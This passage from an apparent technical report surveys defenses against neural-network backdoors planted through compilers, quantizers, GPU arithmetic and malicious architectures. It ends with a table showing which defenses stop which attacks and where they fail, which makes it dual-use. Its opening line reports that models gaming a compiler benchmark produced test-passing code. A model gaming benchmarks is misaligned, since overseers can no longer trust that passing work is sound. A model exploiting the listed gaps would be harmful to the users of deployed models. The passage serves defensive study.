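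These models were gaming a benchmark, and nobody had asked them to plant backdoors. But the finding matters for anyone who accepts compiler code mainly because it passes its tests, as Clifford and colleagues imagined happening with a malicious contribution. Developers may also receive more compiler code written by models in future. The best model trailed PyTorch's compiler by 37% overall, but on some graphs the models' code was up to three times as fast, which already gives developers a reason to use their passes.

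### Repeating the conversion

A build is reproducible if the same source files always give the same result, byte for byte. Simple quantizers such as NF4 suit reproducible builds well because they follow a fixed rule and use no sample data. Anyone with the full-precision weights can rerun the conversion and check every number. This would expose a converter who had altered a model, or a quantizer like QuRA passed off as rounding to the nearest value.

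For GPTQ and other methods that use sample text, the converter would also have to publish the text, the software versions and the settings. Even then, a different chip could add numbers in a different order and change how a borderline weight is rounded. Compiled programs are even harder to reproduce because some compilers time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, so two runs without tampering can produce different code.

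Repeating the conversion does not detect weights crafted to become malicious when quantized. Everyone who quantizes them honestly gets the same malicious model, and the matching files might give users false confidence.

### Using a second compiler

A second, independent compiler can expose an attack like Thompson's, but the method needs adapting for neural networks. TVM and PyTorch's compiler would never produce the same machine code from one network, so nobody can compare their output directly. A user could instead build TVM from its source code with two unrelated C++ compilers, then check that both copies of TVM turn a network into the same program. That would catch a tampered copy of TVM, but not a backdoor in TVM's public source code, because both copies would contain it.

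Another option is to compile the network with both TVM and PyTorch and compare the two programs' outputs on live requests. These requests, unlike test inputs, will include the trigger if someone uses the backdoor. If only one compiler contains ImpNet, the outputs will differ as soon as the attacker sends a triggered input, and the service can withhold the answer.

Running each request through two versions of a network and comparing the answers should raise few false alarms for image classifiers, since compiling an untampered network seldom changes a label. But it roughly doubles the computation. For DcL-BD, one of the two versions should be the uncompiled network, because some backdoors prepared for one compiler also worked under the others, so two compiled versions could agree on the wrong answer. The comparison is harder for text generation, where a single different token can lead to a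 different but equally good answer. The service would have to compare scores token by token on the same text.

### Proving that the compiler preserved the network

In translation validation, a program checks each run of a compiler by trying to prove that the compiled code is equivalent to the original. Such a proof would cover every input to a model, including those with a trigger. The 2025 paper on DcL-BD concluded that one such method, for the compiler-building toolkit MLIR, could not yet address the attack. The method supports only a limited set of well-known compiler steps and looks for logical errors, whereas DcL-BD needs only rounding differences.

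A logical check might be enough for ImpNet, because adding a detector and a second output changes what the network computes even in exact arithmetic. The difficulty is that the proof would have to follow the graph through every step up to the machine code.

Compilation changes each of the two parts of a DcL-BD model so little that a validator checking them separately could approve both, even though the complete network chooses different classes before and after compilation. The validator would have to prove a bound for the complete network, and crafted weights can turn a tiny early difference into a huge one.

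### Making the arithmetic identical

If the audited and deployed programs gave the same results down to the last bit, an attacker would have no difference to exploit. The hardware attack failed on ResNet-18 for the two A100 setups because their results were identical. The same setups gave different results on EfficientNet, so a user would have to check each network separately.

Since 2025, serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang have offered modes that keep the order of additions the same for any batch size. These modes are slower because they don't use the fastest order for each batch. They remove one source of variation, but outputs can still differ between an H100 and an A100, or between a compiled network and an uncompiled one. An auditor can get the same benefit more simply by testing on the production machine with the production settings. The backdoor is then either inactive in both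 the test and production or active in both, though the test may still miss an active backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger. Quantization attacks are a separate matter because quantization changes the weights themselves.

### Signing models

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a secret key. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it, and the user's software checks that the downloaded file has the same fingerprint. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Signing takes little computation because the software only has to read the file once.

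Signatures would expose a model that someone altered after publication, as in the experiments with phone apps. They could also have stopped the fake torchtriton package if the installer had required PyTorch's signature. But a signature proves where a file came from and doesn't show how the model behaves, and an attacker who publishes crafted weights can sign them too.

A signature also stops protecting a model once somebody converts it. Quantization changes nearly every weight, so the original signature no longer matches and the user has to trust the converter's signature instead. The same happens when a defender adds noise or fine-tunes the model. A signed record of the original file, the tool and its settings would help, but mainly if others can use it to repeat the conversion.

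### Checking the architecture

"Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks" (2022), which introduced the checkerboard backdoor, proposed rejecting any architecture in which information can travel from the input to the output without passing through trainable weights. A program can check this by tracing the graph. The rule would catch a detector that reads the image and directly changes the final scores.

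The rule would miss their own backdoor, whose signal passes through trainable layers, and the one in GoogLeNet, whose detector read only the output scores. A stricter rule against any unusual shortcut would catch more backdoors but would also reject some harmless networks.

The same designers suggested looking for components whose outputs stay within the same limits whatever the weights. A detector built from logic gates has this property because it always outputs 0 or 1. Common harmless operations, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, have it too, so a reviewer can use this check only to decide where to look.

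Küchler and colleagues get a much stronger guarantee by checking a narrower property. Their Batch Isolation Checker, which they also used to survey public models, tries to prove that no user's request can affect another user's answer. It numbers the users in a batch and labels every value in the graph with the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced it. Weights have no user number. When an operation combines several values, the result gets the lowest of their low labels and the highest of their high labels.

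For example, a value from user 3 has the labels (3, 3), and multiplying it by a weight leaves them unchanged. Adding a value from user 5 gives (3, 5). The differing labels show that two users' data have mixed, and no later operation can make the labels equal again. If every number in user 3's output has the labels (3, 3), no other request can have influenced it. Storing two labels instead of a full list of users keeps the check manageable. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors, and the owner needs to run the check only once for each version.

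The proof applies to one fixed set of input sizes. A backdoor could be designed to activate only at another size, so the owner has to check every size in use. The proof also assumes that the compiler is trustworthy. In the survey, the checker reached no conclusion on most files. An ordinary architectural backdoor, which changes only the answer to the attacker's own request, would pass the check.

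### Defenses and the attacks they address

The table combines test results with inferences from how each defense works. "Crafted weights" are weights that an attacker prepared for an uncompromised tool or chip.

| Defense | Malicious compiler or quantizer | Crafted weights, quantizer | Crafted weights, compiler or GPU | Malicious architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the weights | No effect | Stops most interval attacks, not outliers | Not tested | No effect |
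| ReQOR, 32 directions | No effect on compilers | Leaves 0% to 12% success | Not designed for this | No effect |
| Clean fine-tuning | No effect | Q-Misalign built to survive it | Leaves 0% to 24% success | Detector survives |
| Noise on the input | Breaks only fragile triggers | No reliable effect | Uneven | Breaks only fragile triggers |
| Ordinary tests of the deployed artifact | Miss secret triggers | Catch frequent, measured behavior | Miss secret triggers | Miss secret triggers |
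| Repeating the conversion | Catches altered results | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Live comparison with the uncompiled network | Catches a triggered input | Possible, but loses the memory savings | Catches a triggered input on the same GPU type as the audit | No effect |
| Bit-identical audit and deployment | No effect | Not possible after rounding | Removes the hidden difference | No effect |
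| Signing | Catches files altered after signing | No effect if the attacker signs | No effect if the attacker signs | No effect if the attacker signs |
| Rejecting paths without weights | No effect after the check | No effect | No effect | Catches some designs |
| Batch Isolation Checker | Assumes an honest compiler | No effect | No effect | Rules out mixing between users |
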